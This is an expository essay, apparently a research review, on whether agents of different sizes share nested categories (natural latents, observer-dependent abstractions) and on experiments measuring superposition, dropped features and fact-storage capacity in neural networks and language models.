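A variable Λ is redundant if either card alone determines it, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. A natural latent both mediates and is redundant. The suit is a natural latent, since either card reveals it and the ranks are otherwise unrelated. Colour is redundant but does not mediate, because the two cards share a suit as well as a colour. The whole first card mediates but is not redundant, because the second card doesn't reveal the first card's rank.

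Wentworth and Lorell prove that any latent that mediates determines any latent that is redundant. In the card game, suppose some value of Bob's latent left both hearts and spades possible. The cards are independent given that value, so Bob would expect to sometimes see a heart with a spade. But he and Alice both predict this never happens. Each value of Bob's latent must therefore leave only one suit possible, so his latent determines Alice's, which is the suit.

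They also prove the converse. Bob could choose either card as his latent, since each one mediates. Alice's latent is therefore guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever he chooses, only if she can recover it from each card alone. So if her latent mediates, the guarantee holds only if it is natural.

By the theorem, a smaller agent's partition is a coarsening of a larger agent's if the larger agent's latent accounts for everything two parts of the world have in common and the smaller agent keeps only what each part reveals on its own. A partition based only on colour is therefore a coarsening of one based on suit, but a partition based on whether the first card is a court card is not.

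The guarantee also requires the larger agent to have room for the whole natural latent. An agent with three labels might separate hearts, diamonds and black cards, while an agent with two labels might group hearts with spades and diamonds with clubs. The smaller agent then separates spades from clubs, which the larger one merges, although both keep only redundant information.

Exact natural latents are rare because one exists only if the two parts are independent given some quantity on which they always agree. Wentworth and Lorell therefore prove an approximate version, in which a few bits of uncertainty may remain. Their example is a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, tossed in two batches of 1,000. The side that comes up more often in the first batch is almost always the same in the second, so knowing the first majority leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of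 uncertainty about the second. According to the theorem, someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first batch. The theorem's error bound grows with the number of observables, so treating 1,000 die rolls as two batches of 500 gives a tighter bound than treating them as 1,000 separate observations.

These theorems don't include capacity. They assume that the agents already make the same predictions, but an agent with too little memory will often make worse ones. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a system with limited bandwidth will tend to represent natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates. They present this as an intuition, not a theorem.

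A natural latent may also not determine where the boundaries between categories fall. Temperature is approximately a natural latent of a gas, but it varies continuously. If one agent can store only two levels of temperature and another only three, their levels need not nest, as with the agents that stored a number between 0 and 1. *The Plan − 2025 Update* acknowledges a related gap, that natural latents help specify what information has to be passed around but help much less with how to represent it.

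There may also be too many natural latents. Robert Adragna, a fellow in an agent foundations programme, points out that the dogs in any subset of a collection may share something beyond being dogs, such as having three legs and grey fur. Ten dogs have 1,023 non-empty subsets. One possible answer is that some latents are natural over much larger parts of the world than others, and so are more useful. But an agent that can't track every latent must still choose some, and a larger agent may choose differently.

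### The case that categories depend on the observer

Alfred Harwood argues in *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) that two systems share categories almost entirely because the systems are similar. If one system sees through a colour camera and another through a black-and-white one, only the first is likely to develop a category for blue. He suspects that one could prevent a system from forming any given category by giving the system different sensors.

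In Harwood's main example, two systems have the same sensors and differ only in their goals. They play a game on a six-by-six grid, where each can turn pixels black or white. System A scores points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. System B scores points for black pixels in the central four-by-four square and white ones around the rim. With unlimited memory, either system could store a separate rule for each of the 36 pixels. If their programs have to be short, he expects A to group the pixels into top and bottom, and B into centre and rim.

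Neither grouping is a coarsening of the other, because the centre and the rim each contain pixels from both halves. Giving B more categories doesn't necessarily make A's grouping a coarsening of B's. If B's goal also required it to distinguish the four innermost pixels, B would need three categories to A's two, but each would still contain pixels from both halves.

Soto (2024), in *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, put a similar objection to Wentworth in a conversation about gases. Pressure and the position of a single molecule group the possible arrangements of molecules differently, and someone who cares only about that molecule learns almost nothing about its position from the pressure. Wentworth replied that chaos prevents such an observer from predicting the molecule's later position any better than pressure, volume and temperature allow, unless the earlier measurements were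 extremely precise. The observer can discard more information but can't choose to track whatever it likes. He agreed, however, that an observer with different sensors could have different natural summaries.

Physicists also make choices when they coarse-grain. In Boltzmann's definition, the entropy of a gas depends on how many microscopic arrangements count as the same large-scale state. Positions and velocities are continuous, so physicists have to divide them into cells before counting, and the laws of motion don't specify the cells. Some of these choices don't affect the differences in entropy between states. Halving the size of every cell, for instance, adds the same amount to the entropy of every state of a given gas.

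Other choices depend on what an observer can do. Suppose a wall separates two isotopes of the same gas. A physicist who can't tell the isotopes apart removes the wall, sees no change, and still predicts the pressure and temperature correctly. A physicist with a membrane that lets only one isotope through could have used the mixing to do work, so for her the entropy has risen. Their descriptions differ but nest, because the second physicist keeps all the first one's distinctions and adds one. So categories that depend on the observer don't necessarily cross.

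Defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis mostly reply that it concerns capable, general-purpose agents. One defender, replying to Harwood's post, points out that humans can't see infrared or radio waves, yet came to use both concepts as their abilities grew. The same defender accepts that weaker agents use only some of the natural abstractions, and that their sensors and goals affect which ones. On this view, the abstractions form a discrete shared set, so weak agents choose from it instead of drawing boundaries anywhere.

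If limited agents all select their distinctions from the same list, each one's categories would be coarser versions of those of an agent that had the whole list. But a smaller agent's categories might not be coarser versions of a larger agent's if both have only part of the list, because the larger agent might leave out a distinction that the smaller one keeps.

Wentworth argues that goals should matter less to general agents because an agent may not learn until late what it has to achieve. In a game that reveals its winning condition only near the end, a player benefits from gathering resources and information that would help with many possible conditions. Other agents can have a similar effect. Another reply to Harwood notes that if A and B played on the same board, A would have to learn about the centre and the rim to predict B's moves.

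Harwood answers this kind of argument by saying that humans can learn what a honeybee's dance means, but that it took years of study by people who cared about the question. He thinks calling this natural convergence is misleading. The disagreement is partly about what an agent could learn and partly about what it will represent by default. The default matters more for an agent with limited capacity, since it can't keep every concept it can learn.

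*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) takes a position between these two. It compares concepts to the body shapes of sharks and dolphins, which evolved separately under similar pressures. Every physical mind is under pressure to save memory and computation, so concepts such as solid objects should be widespread. Other concepts may depend on an agent's scale, senses or design. For example, image classifiers usually agree with people about what is an apple, but a change people barely notice can make a classifier label an apple as a toaster. Classifiers trained to give consistent answers at several resolutions are harder to fool. The changes that do fool them tend to make sense to people, such as adding a dark outline and snow to turn a cloud into a mountain. The agreement on ordinary images is therefore real, but how well it withstands such changes depends on the classifier's design.

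### Conditions that make nesting likely

The agents that stored a number between 0 and 1 had the same sensors and the same goal, so those two conditions can't guarantee nesting. Their problem lacked a hierarchy. A problem has one if the things in it can be arranged in a tree so that the penalty for confusing any two depends only on the smallest branch that contains both. The tiger, lion, bush and fern fit this description. The best two groups are animals and plants, and the best three come from dividing one of these.

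The same holds for any tree of losses, however common each state is. A new guess helps only the states on branches that have no guess yet, so an agent can add guesses one at a time, always where they reduce the loss most, and never needs to remove one. The optimal partitions can therefore always be arranged in a sequence where each one divides a group from the one before, though ties can lead two agents to different sequences. Categories of living things may come close to this pattern because related species inherit many of the same traits, but quantities such as temperature and size do not.

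A larger agent is more likely to preserve a smaller agent's distinctions if its goals include the smaller agent's, even if it also has other goals, and if it has enough capacity to serve them all. In the pixel game, an agent that had to play for both A's and B's scores would need four categories: the top and bottom of the centre, and the top and bottom of the rim. A's and B's partitions are both coarser versions of this one. A large agent that specialises in something else has no such reason to preserve a smaller agent's distinctions.

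A similar condition applies to sensors. An agent with a colour camera can work out the black-and-white image, so it can in principle keep every distinction that an agent with a black-and-white camera keeps. An agent that only sees and an agent that only smells each receive information the other lacks, and extra memory can't make up for that.

Even when nesting is not exact, it may hold approximately. For two numbers picked at random between 0 and 1, there is a 1 in 18 chance that the agent with two labels separates them and the agent with three merges them. If the larger agent has 101 labels instead of three, the chance falls to about 1 in 20,000, and only numbers less than 0.01 apart can be affected. So when two agents share a goal like this one and differ greatly in size, the distinctions that only the smaller agent keeps should be few and slight. Agents of similar size, or with different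 goals, can differ in much more important ways.

Whether the categories nest also depends on how the larger agent developed. If it grew from a smaller one only by dividing existing categories, the smaller agent's categories are coarser versions of its own, though they may be less accurate as a result of that restriction. Learners can change in other ways too. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how concepts split, merge and change their boundaries as experience accumulates. Changing a category's boundaries doesn't always lose a distinction. Zoologists still distinguish whales from cows, even though they moved whales from the fish to the mammals, the class that includes cows.

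## Experiments with small neural networks that have more features than dimensions

A layer of a neural network represents each situation as a list of numbers, one for each unit, rather than as a single label. The layer therefore has as many dimensions as units. Researchers often describe what a layer represents in terms of features, which are properties of the input such as "mentions a dog" or "is written in French". In the simplest account, each feature has its own direction in the layer's space, and the layer's state is the sum of the directions of all the features present, each multiplied by the strength of that feature. At most m directions can be at right angles to one another in m dimensions, so a layer with more features than dimensions has to let some directions overlap or leave some features out.

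To see which of these happens, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a network simple enough to inspect completely. Its input x is a list of n feature strengths. The network multiplies this list by a matrix W to get a shorter list of m numbers, h = Wx, and then tries to reconstruct the input:

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, and multiplying h by Wᵀ measures how far h points in each of these directions. The offsets b shift each output up or down, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared error of the reconstruction, with errors on more important features counting more.

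Without the ReLU, the best the network can do is keep m features and drop the rest. With it, the result depends on how often the features are active. Elhage and colleagues gave the network five features of unequal importance and two dimensions. When every feature was active in every input, the network gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four of them as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. Representing more features than there are dimensions by letting their directions overlap is called superposition. Interference is the error that overlapping features cause in one another's readings.

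### Two features in one dimension

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two features share one dimension, so the internal state is a single number. Each feature is independently on with probability p and off otherwise.

The network could store only the first feature and always report the second as off. It is then wrong whenever the second feature is on, so its average squared error is p. Or it could store the features in opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂. A state of 1 then means that only the first feature is on, and −1 means that only the second is. The state is 0 when both features are off or both are on, and the network reports both as off in either case. Both are on with probability p², and the network then makes two errors, so its average squared error is 2p².

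If each feature is on 1% of the time, dropping one gives an error of 0.01, while sharing the dimension gives an error fifty times smaller, 0.0002. Sharing gives the smaller error as long as each feature is on less than half the time. A network that drops a feature can do slightly better by outputting that feature's average value instead of "off", and sharing is then better only if each feature is on less than a third of the time.

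Dropping the second feature merges any two situations that differ only in that feature. Sharing one dimension between the two features merges only "both on" with "both off", and "both on" hardly ever happens if the features are rare.

A single dimension doesn't force even this much merging. If the network computed h = x₁ + 2x₂, the four situations would give the states 0, 1, 2 and 3, and a lookup table could recover both features. The toy network can't decode these states, because the first feature would be off, on, off and on as h rises, and the network's output for a feature can't rise, fall and rise again. Precision limits how many situations the layer can keep apart, as it does for an agent that stores its history in one real number. Shi and colleagues note that m numbers between −R and R can form at most (1 + 2R/δ)^m distinguishable combinations if distinguishable values must be at least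 δ apart. With R = 1 and δ = 0.01, that is about 7.7 bits per dimension.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features in two dimensions. Suppose red, green and blue point in directions 120° apart. Equal amounts of all three cancel out, so a dark red with strengths of 1/3, 0 and 0 has the same internal state as a salmon pink with strengths of 1, 2/3 and 2/3, and no decoder can tell them apart. But if no input contains more than two of the three colours, every input has its own state. Any linear map from n feature strengths to fewer than n numbers has such collisions, but they matter only if the colliding inputs occur.

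Single neurons are the wrong place to look for merging, because a neuron can respond to two features even when the network still distinguishes them. Ivanitskiy and colleagues mention a neuron in the human brain that responded to pictures of both Jennifer Aniston and Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features have a neuron each, rotating their directions by 45° makes both neurons respond to both features. This loses no information, because rotating the directions back restores the original code.

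### Why narrow networks drop features

Two random directions in a space with 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.03, on a scale where 1 means identical. If features lie along such directions and only one is active, the others register as about 0.03 instead of 0, and a small negative offset removes the error. Interference adds up when more features are active. With 50 active features whose strengths average 1, the total interference with any other feature is typically about 0.25 in 1,000 dimensions, but about 0.8 in 100 dimensions, which the network can hardly distinguish from a feature that is really there.

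In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the toy network on 10,000 equally important features. Each feature had a 0.5% chance of being active, so on average 50 were active at once. The strength of an active feature was a random number between 0 and 2.

In wide networks, every feature had a direction of nearly the same length. In narrow ones, some features had directions of ordinary length and the rest had directions of almost zero length, so the network barely represented them. All the features were equally common and equally important. Narrow networks still represented more features than they had dimensions, so they used superposition for some features and dropped the others.

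The explanation compares the error from dropping a feature with the error from interference between features. At any width m, dropping a feature adds about 0.0067 to the average squared error, which is the feature's mean squared strength (4/3) multiplied by its probability (0.005). If the network represents all the features, interference adds about 0.88/m per feature, according to Guo and colleagues' approximate formula. The two errors are equal at a width of about 130. However, each extra feature that the network represents also interferes with all the others, which doubles the width at which representing the last feature starts to reduce the total error.

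In general, the critical width grows as

Ē · ln(n/Ē),

where Ē is the average number of active features. Here that is 50 × ln 200, or about 265, up to a constant of order one. The trained networks with these settings represented every feature at widths of 350 and above.

| | Far below the critical width | Far above it |
|---|---|---|
| Main source of error | dropped features | interference |
| Average error per feature | (4/3) · Ē/n | (2/3) · Ē²/(mn) · ln(n/Ē) |
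| Effect of doubling the width | very small | error roughly halves |
| Effect of 100 active features instead of 50 | error doubles | error rises about 3.5 times |

The total number of features has little effect on the critical width. With 10,000 features and 50 active at a time, the formula gives a width of about 265. Increasing the total to a million raises this to about 495, while keeping the total at 10,000 and doubling the number active to 100 raises it to about 460. So a network may need little extra width to represent a world with many more kinds of things, provided that few of them appear at once.

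The fraction of features that a network represents rises continuously with its width until it reaches 100%. But at any given width, each feature is either clearly represented or almost absent. The best way to divide bits among several quantities follows a similar pattern.

### Which features a network drops

When all the features are alike, the random directions a network starts with presumably determine which ones it drops. A narrower network could therefore keep some features that a wider one drops.

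Differences in frequency make this less likely. Guo and colleagues also trained networks on features whose frequencies followed a power law, with the frequency of the i-th most common feature proportional to i^(−ε). The networks were more likely to represent common features, and rare ones were the last to be added as the width grew. If two networks both keep the most common features they have room for, the narrower network's features are a subset of the wider one's. Importance had a similar effect in the experiments by Elhage and colleagues, where the least important features were the first to be dropped.

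Uneven frequencies also raised the critical width, because representing the rarest features reduced the error less. Total error still fell, since the network used more of its space for common features. For values of ε well above 1, the features no longer split into two groups, and the length of a feature's direction declined gradually from the most common features to the rarest. The frequencies of words and word fragments in ordinary text follow a power law with an exponent close to 1, so language may be near the limit of where the theory of a sharp split applies.

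A network with fewer dimensions than features can therefore keep every feature, with some interference, so it doesn't have to merge situations that differ in a single feature. Below the critical width, training leads it to drop some features, and it then treats situations that differ only in those features as practically the same. Its offsets for the dropped features usually end up negative, so its output always shows them as absent and, in Leung's terms, the network ignores them.

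But even a very narrow network doesn't have to drop features. Guo and colleagues trained a variant that can't drop any, because all its directions must have the same length. It keeps some information about every feature, but below the critical width its readings are so noisy that dropping some features gives a lower average error. The critical width is where dropping features starts to lower this measure of error for this particular network, not a limit on what the layer could store. Specifying which 50 of 10,000 features are active takes about 450 bits, which 59 dimensions could hold at 7.7 bits per dimension.

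### How the reader of a layer affects what it can recover

The width a network needs also depends on how later layers read the features. When two rare features share one dimension, the toy network recovers both almost perfectly. But Shi and colleagues calculate that a linear readout cannot explain more than half of the variation in either feature, however rare they are. A researcher who tested the layer with a linear readout might wrongly conclude that the network had partly merged the two.

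*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that a single linear readout needs a width that grows almost as the square of the number of features active at once. Nonlinear methods that exploit sparsity need a width that grows only in proportion to that number, apart from logarithmic factors, so the gap between the two widths grows as more features are active. In both cases, the total number of features can grow exponentially with the width.

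Ivanitskiy and colleagues analyse a readout like the toy network's, which only has to identify which features are active. They prove that, for suitably spread directions, the readout succeeds with high probability on random combinations of up to order m/log n active features, where m is the number of dimensions and n is the number of features. If it has to succeed on every possible combination, their guarantee covers only about √m active features. For a fixed n, quadrupling m therefore raises the guaranteed number about fourfold if rare failures are acceptable, but only twofold if none are.

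### Overlap and the performance of larger models

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used the toy network to explain why wider language models make better predictions. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing how strongly training shrinks or lengthens the feature directions.

With weak superposition, a network represents only the most common features, and its loss is roughly the total frequency of the features it leaves out. How much extra width helps then depends on how many moderately common features are left out. For example, if the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^(−1.2), doubling the width of a network with no superposition lowers the loss by only about 13%.

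With strong superposition, every feature has a direction and the loss comes from interference. The average squared overlap between well-spread directions in m dimensions is about 1/m, so doubling m, the model's width, halves the loss. Liu and colleagues found this scaling for a wide range of feature frequencies. When the frequency of the i-th most common feature fell faster than about i^(−1.5), the loss fell even more quickly with width.

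Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token (a word or part of a word) as a feature, and took its direction from the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into predictions. These models fit tens of thousands of tokens into at most a few thousand dimensions. The average squared overlap between the tokens' directions fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width, or number of dimensions. They also split the loss into a part that depends on width and a part that doesn't, such as the unpredictability of the text itself. The first part fell as m^(−0.91 ± 0.04), so doubling the width reduced it by about 47%.

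This is close to the 50% that the toy network predicts, and far from what we would expect if wider models did better mainly by adding tokens that narrower ones had dropped. But other mechanisms could give a similar exponent. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier theory in which the loss also falls as 1/m, because a wider network averages over more noisy copies of the same computation. The measured overlaps don't identify the mechanism either, since random directions would have the same average squared overlap.

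Wider models also tend to be deeper, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of width. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the other layers contribute to the loss, and they assume that this contribution falls at a similar rate. Their measurements also cover only tokens, which are all in the model's vocabulary from the start, so they can't show whether the model's middle layers lack some rarer or more abstract feature. Shi and colleagues suggest a more direct test, which is to change the width or the frequencies of features and check whether interference predicts the change in loss.

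There is some evidence that language models drop features too. *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that small models trained to imitate a larger one could not get below a certain loss if they were too narrow. It attributes this floor to dropped features and gives a critical width of the same form, Ē · ln(n/Ē). For a language model, however, both Ē and n have to be estimated.

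### Features that occur together

Most of these experiments assume that features occur independently, which isn't true of real text or images. Elhage and colleagues tried six features in two dimensions, arranged in three pairs whose features were always active together but with unrelated strengths. When the pairs were active less than about 5% of the time, the network gave all six features separate directions. As the pairs became active more often, first one pair collapsed into a single direction, then two, and eventually all three. For a collapsed pair, the network stores the sum of the two strengths and loses the difference, so it merges cases that have the same sum. Strengths of 0.8 and 0.2, for example, leave it in the same state as 0.2 and 0.8.

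Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, used data with more realistic correlations. They trained the toy network to record which of 10,000 common words occurred in passages from Wikipedia. Interference between correlated words can help the network. "December" and "Christmas" often occur in the same passage, so if their directions overlap, the presence of one counts as evidence for the other. At a width of 200, words formed clear clusters, such as verbs, names and sports. The clusters were weaker at a width of 800, unless training also penalised large weights.

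A smaller experiment shows the effect of width more clearly. It used 12 features whose correlations formed a circle, like the months of the year. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle, so neighbours had similar directions. With six to ten dimensions, it mostly arranged them in pairs with opposite directions, and with 12 it gave each feature its own dimension. In these experiments, narrow networks relied on what related features have in common, while wider networks separated those features.

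These networks group things that occur together, whereas the best rate-distortion codes group things that can be confused with little harm. These are often the same things, but two drugs may appear together in many medical texts precisely because doctors must not mix them up.

Correlation between features can raise or lower the critical width. In one test, Guo and colleagues made the number of active features vary more from input to input than it would if the features were independent, and the critical width rose. But if all features are always active together at the same strength, one dimension is enough to represent them.

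### Who decides what counts as a feature

In a toy network the researchers choose the list of features, but nobody has such a list for a language model. Elhage and colleagues tentatively define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, a definition they admit is slightly circular. If researchers count "Christmas" and "December" as one feature, they won't count it as a loss when a network merges the two.

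*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives conditions under which the list of features is not arbitrary. Suppose a list describes every internal state of a network exactly, using at most K features at once, and the features occur in every combination. Then any other list that also describes every state, and can't be shortened without using more features at once, must sometimes use at least 2K at once, so it needs much longer descriptions for some inputs. But correlated features don't occur in every combination, so the theorem may not apply where choosing a list is hardest. Shi and colleagues also describe evidence that some concepts in language models occupy several dimensions or lie along curves, which doesn't fit a list with one direction per feature.

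Researchers usually estimate the features of a trained network with sparse autoencoders, which look for directions that can be combined, a few at a time, to reconstruct the network's internal states. An error in the total number of features would have little effect on the estimated critical width, because that number enters only through a logarithm, but an error in the number of features active at once would have a much larger effect.

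### Computing with overlapping features

The toy network only has to reproduce its input, while a useful network has to compute something new from it. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to output the absolute values of more features than it had neurons, which showed that a network can compute in superposition. But computing with features can take far more neurons than storing them.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove this with a counting argument. Suppose a network receives 1,000 on/off features and has to output them in a different order, which its weights determine. There are 1,000! possible orders. For the network to be capable of every order, its weights need at least that many possible settings, which takes about 8,500 bits. With 8-bit weights in a single square matrix, the network needs at least 33 neurons. For a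 million features, the minimum is about 1,520.

In general, a network with m neurons can compute at most about m²/log m features of this kind, although it could represent exponentially many. Adler and Shavit prove similar limits for networks that are allowed some mistakes, and for networks that must compute whether certain pairs of features are both active. They also construct networks that come close to the limit when at most two features are active at once. Shi and colleagues stress that the limit applies to an architecture that must be able to perform any task in a large family. A network built for one task may need far fewer neurons.

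It is harder to tell what trained networks do. Shi and colleagues recount a dispute that began when Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. The network did better than one that handles 50 features perfectly and drops the rest, which seemed to show that it computed more features than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues later found that the advantage came from the task accidentally mixing the features, and that it disappeared without the mixing.

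Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained such a network without the mixing, and varied the penalty for errors. With the usual squared error, the network computed half of the features and dropped the others. When they used the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors much more heavily, the network computed all 100 features about equally well. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. The outputs were about a fifth too small, so the network kept every feature but had a moderate error on all of them. The number of neurons was the same in both cases, so only the penalty determined whether the network dropped half of the features.

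## Experiments that give language models more facts than they can store

In a toy network, researchers know what the network has dropped because they chose the features. They can do something similar with a language model by inventing the facts they train it on. If they pick a fictional person's university at random, nothing else in the training text helps predict it, so the model can reliably get it right only by storing it. Real facts often take less storage, because a model can guess that someone called Giulia Rossi was born in Italy.

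With random facts, researchers also know exactly how much there is to store. For example, a university picked at random from a list of 300 takes log2 300, or about 8.2, bits to store. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, give another reason for choosing the facts at random. Someone could build any fixed list of facts into a model's design, and the model would then need no memory for them.

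### How much a parameter can store

Allen-Zhu and Li wrote biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. These details come to 47.6 bits per person, not counting the name. They trained models on the biographies of 10,000 to 10 million such people. The models had 1 million to 500 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network.

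The researchers calculated how much each model had stored from the probabilities it gave to the right answers. If a model gives the right university a probability of one half, it has stored about 7.2 of the 8.2 bits needed to identify the university, and 1 bit is still missing. The best models stored slightly more than 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3, whatever their depth or width. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 10 million parameters can store the names and other facts of about 350,000 people.

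The models needed about 1,000 exposures to each fact during training to reach this figure. With 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. Rounding the trained parameters from 16 bits to 8 made almost no difference, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced storage to about 0.7 bits per parameter.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on strings of 64 tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each string contained 704 bits. They measured how many fewer bits were needed to describe the strings with the trained model's help. As they added strings, this saving rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. One model with 6.9 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 strings. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits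 per parameter, so the models did not use most of the extra precision for storage.

The two estimates come from different data and training, so neither is a universal constant. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the method of Morris and colleagues with random labels and found only 0.78 to 0.83 bits per parameter. Training may miss the best possible parameters, so all these figures are lower bounds on what the networks could hold. In all these experiments, storage grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses this relationship to estimate the size of released models from the facts they recall.

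Extra computation doesn't seem to let a model store more facts in the same number of parameters. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) repeated the biography test on models that run the same layers several times. This looping did not increase how much the models stored per parameter, according to *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026).

When the list of facts is short, recall can rise abruptly as model size increases. In *Too Big to Think* (2025), a model with 1,930 parameters recalled 8.2% of a list of capital cities, and one with 6,220 recalled the whole list. But the smaller model's training never converged, so its low recall may reflect trouble learning as well as limited capacity.

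### Why a model may accept false statements

*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) proves that, under a common training objective, a model with too little memory does better to accept every fact along with some false statements than to forget some of the facts.

They consider a huge pool of plausible statements, a tiny random share of which are facts. For each statement, the model gives a confidence x that it is a fact. The penalty, called log loss, is −ln x for a fact and −ln(1 − x) for a non-fact, so it is largest for confident mistakes. Guo and Li prove that the best use of limited memory gives every fact the same high confidence. Some non-facts get exactly that confidence too, and all the others get zero. With b bits of memory per fact, the share of non-facts that the model confuses with facts is

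2^(−b).

With 5 bits of memory per fact, a model gives 1/32 of non-facts, or about 3%, the same confidence as facts. If facts and non-facts count equally in the average loss, the best confidence for the facts and these non-facts is 32/33, or 97%. Giving facts four times the weight raises that confidence to 99%, but with the same memory, the share of non-facts that receive it stays at 1/32.

Guo and Li describe a construction for yes-or-no answers that helps explain the formula. A fixed random rule turns each statement into a row of numbers. The model stores a list of numbers chosen so that combining it with the row for any fact gives zero. Each fact adds one condition on the list, which uses up log2 32 = 5 bits if the result can take 32 values. The result for a non-fact is equally likely to be any of the 32 values, so one non-fact in 32 gives zero by chance and passes as a fact.

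Ignoring low-confidence answers doesn't solve the problem, because any threshold that rejects these non-facts also rejects every fact. The model can accept fewer non-facts by rejecting some facts too. With 5 bits per fact, a model that rejects half of the facts can accept only one non-fact in 4,096. If the half it keeps were chosen in advance, it would have 10 bits for each fact it keeps and would accept one non-fact in 1,024. The lower rate is possible because the model can keep whichever half is easiest to store.

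Guo and Li tested the theorem on transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They trained small ones, with 8,767, 15,145 and 33,085 parameters, to recognise 15,145 facts, each a random string of 15 letters. Separating these facts perfectly from all other strings would take about 58 bits per fact, far more than such models can store. Every training step included all the facts and an equal number of new random non-facts.

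As predicted, the models gave some non-facts the same high confidence as the facts. Guo and Li calculated that the models' confidence scores contained about 12% more information about the facts than the theorem requires for the same losses, so the models came fairly close to the best possible use of memory. The results matched the theory less clearly when errors on facts had little weight, because the scores for facts and non-facts both spread out. The theorem assumes that facts are rare. In further tests, the excess information was 12–20% when up to 3% of the possible strings were facts, but 40–45% when 30% were.

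Guo and Li also used Qwen3.5-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model already trained on ordinary text. They left its parameters fixed and trained an adapter, a small set of added parameters, to recognise 10,000 facts. In some runs the facts were random 13-digit numbers, and in others the ISBNs of real books, mixed with false ones that had realistic prefixes and valid check digits. The twelve runs had overheads of 14–22%. The model's earlier training helped it learn quickly, but the overhead was no lower for ISBNs than for random numbers.

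The adapters stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per added parameter, about a tenth of the small transformers' rate. The number of trained parameters is therefore a poor guide to how much a model stores when training methods differ this much.

### Spreading a fixed memory over more facts

Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, study a learner that has to answer questions instead of judging statements. There are N possible questions, and each has one of K answers, picked at random. The learner sees the answers to M of the questions and keeps B bits about them. It then has to answer a question drawn from all N. Wang and colleagues prove that its error rate E satisfies

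E ≥ (M/N) · δ(B/M) + (1 − M/N) · (1 − 1/K).

Here δ(r) is the lowest error rate possible with r bits per fact, which follows from the rate-distortion function. The first term covers the questions the learner has seen, and the second covers the rest, where it can only guess.

With ten possible answers, storing one exactly takes log2 10, or 3.32 bits, so 160 bits are enough for 48 facts. If there are 5,000 possible questions, the lowest error rates are:

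| Facts seen | Bits per fact | Error on facts seen | Error on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.2 | 1% | 89% |
| 100 | 1.6 | 28% | 89% |
| 500 | 0.32 | 65% | 88% |
| 5,000 | 0.032 | 83% | 83% |

As a learner that uses its memory perfectly sees more facts, it gets a larger share of them wrong. Its error over all the questions still falls slightly, because even a very poor memory of an answer is better than a guess.

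With 500 facts, the learner could store 48 exactly and guess the rest, which would give it about 93 right answers. The bound allows about 174, which a learner could reach in principle by using a numbered collection of 2^160 random answer sheets, each with an answer to all 500 questions. A typical sheet has about 50 right answers, but the best one has about 174, and the learner needs only 160 bits to store its number. No real learner could search so many sheets. The bound is also loose because it leaves out the roughly 2,340 bits needed to record which 500 of the 5,000 questions the learner has seen.

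### Adding facts to a trained model

Wang and colleagues then tested whether real models fail in a similar way. They invented names, gave each a random digit from 0 to 9, and trained adapters on these pairs. Guessing at random gives an error of 90%. They varied the number of facts and the adapter's rank, which sets how many parameters it adds. The errors for Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, were:

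| Facts added | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5.2% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| 2,048 | 11.8% | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| 8,192 | 70.4% | 38.2% | 10.5% |
| 28,672 | 88.4% | 86.2% | 71.2% |

At higher ranks, the failure began at a larger number of facts, as the theory predicts. Three larger models with rank-16 adapters showed the same pattern, with errors of 29–43% at 8,192 facts and 82–86% at 28,672.

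We can't tell from these averages whether an adapter stored some facts well or all of them weakly. The rank-4 error at 8,192 facts, for instance, is what we would expect if the adapter kept 2,048 facts as well as before and the model guessed the rest. At 28,672 facts, however, all three adapters did worse than they would have if they had kept 8,192 facts as well as before and ignored the others. Their errors were 88%, 86% and 71%, instead of about 84%, 75% and 67%. The additional facts must have interfered with facts that the adapters had been able to store.

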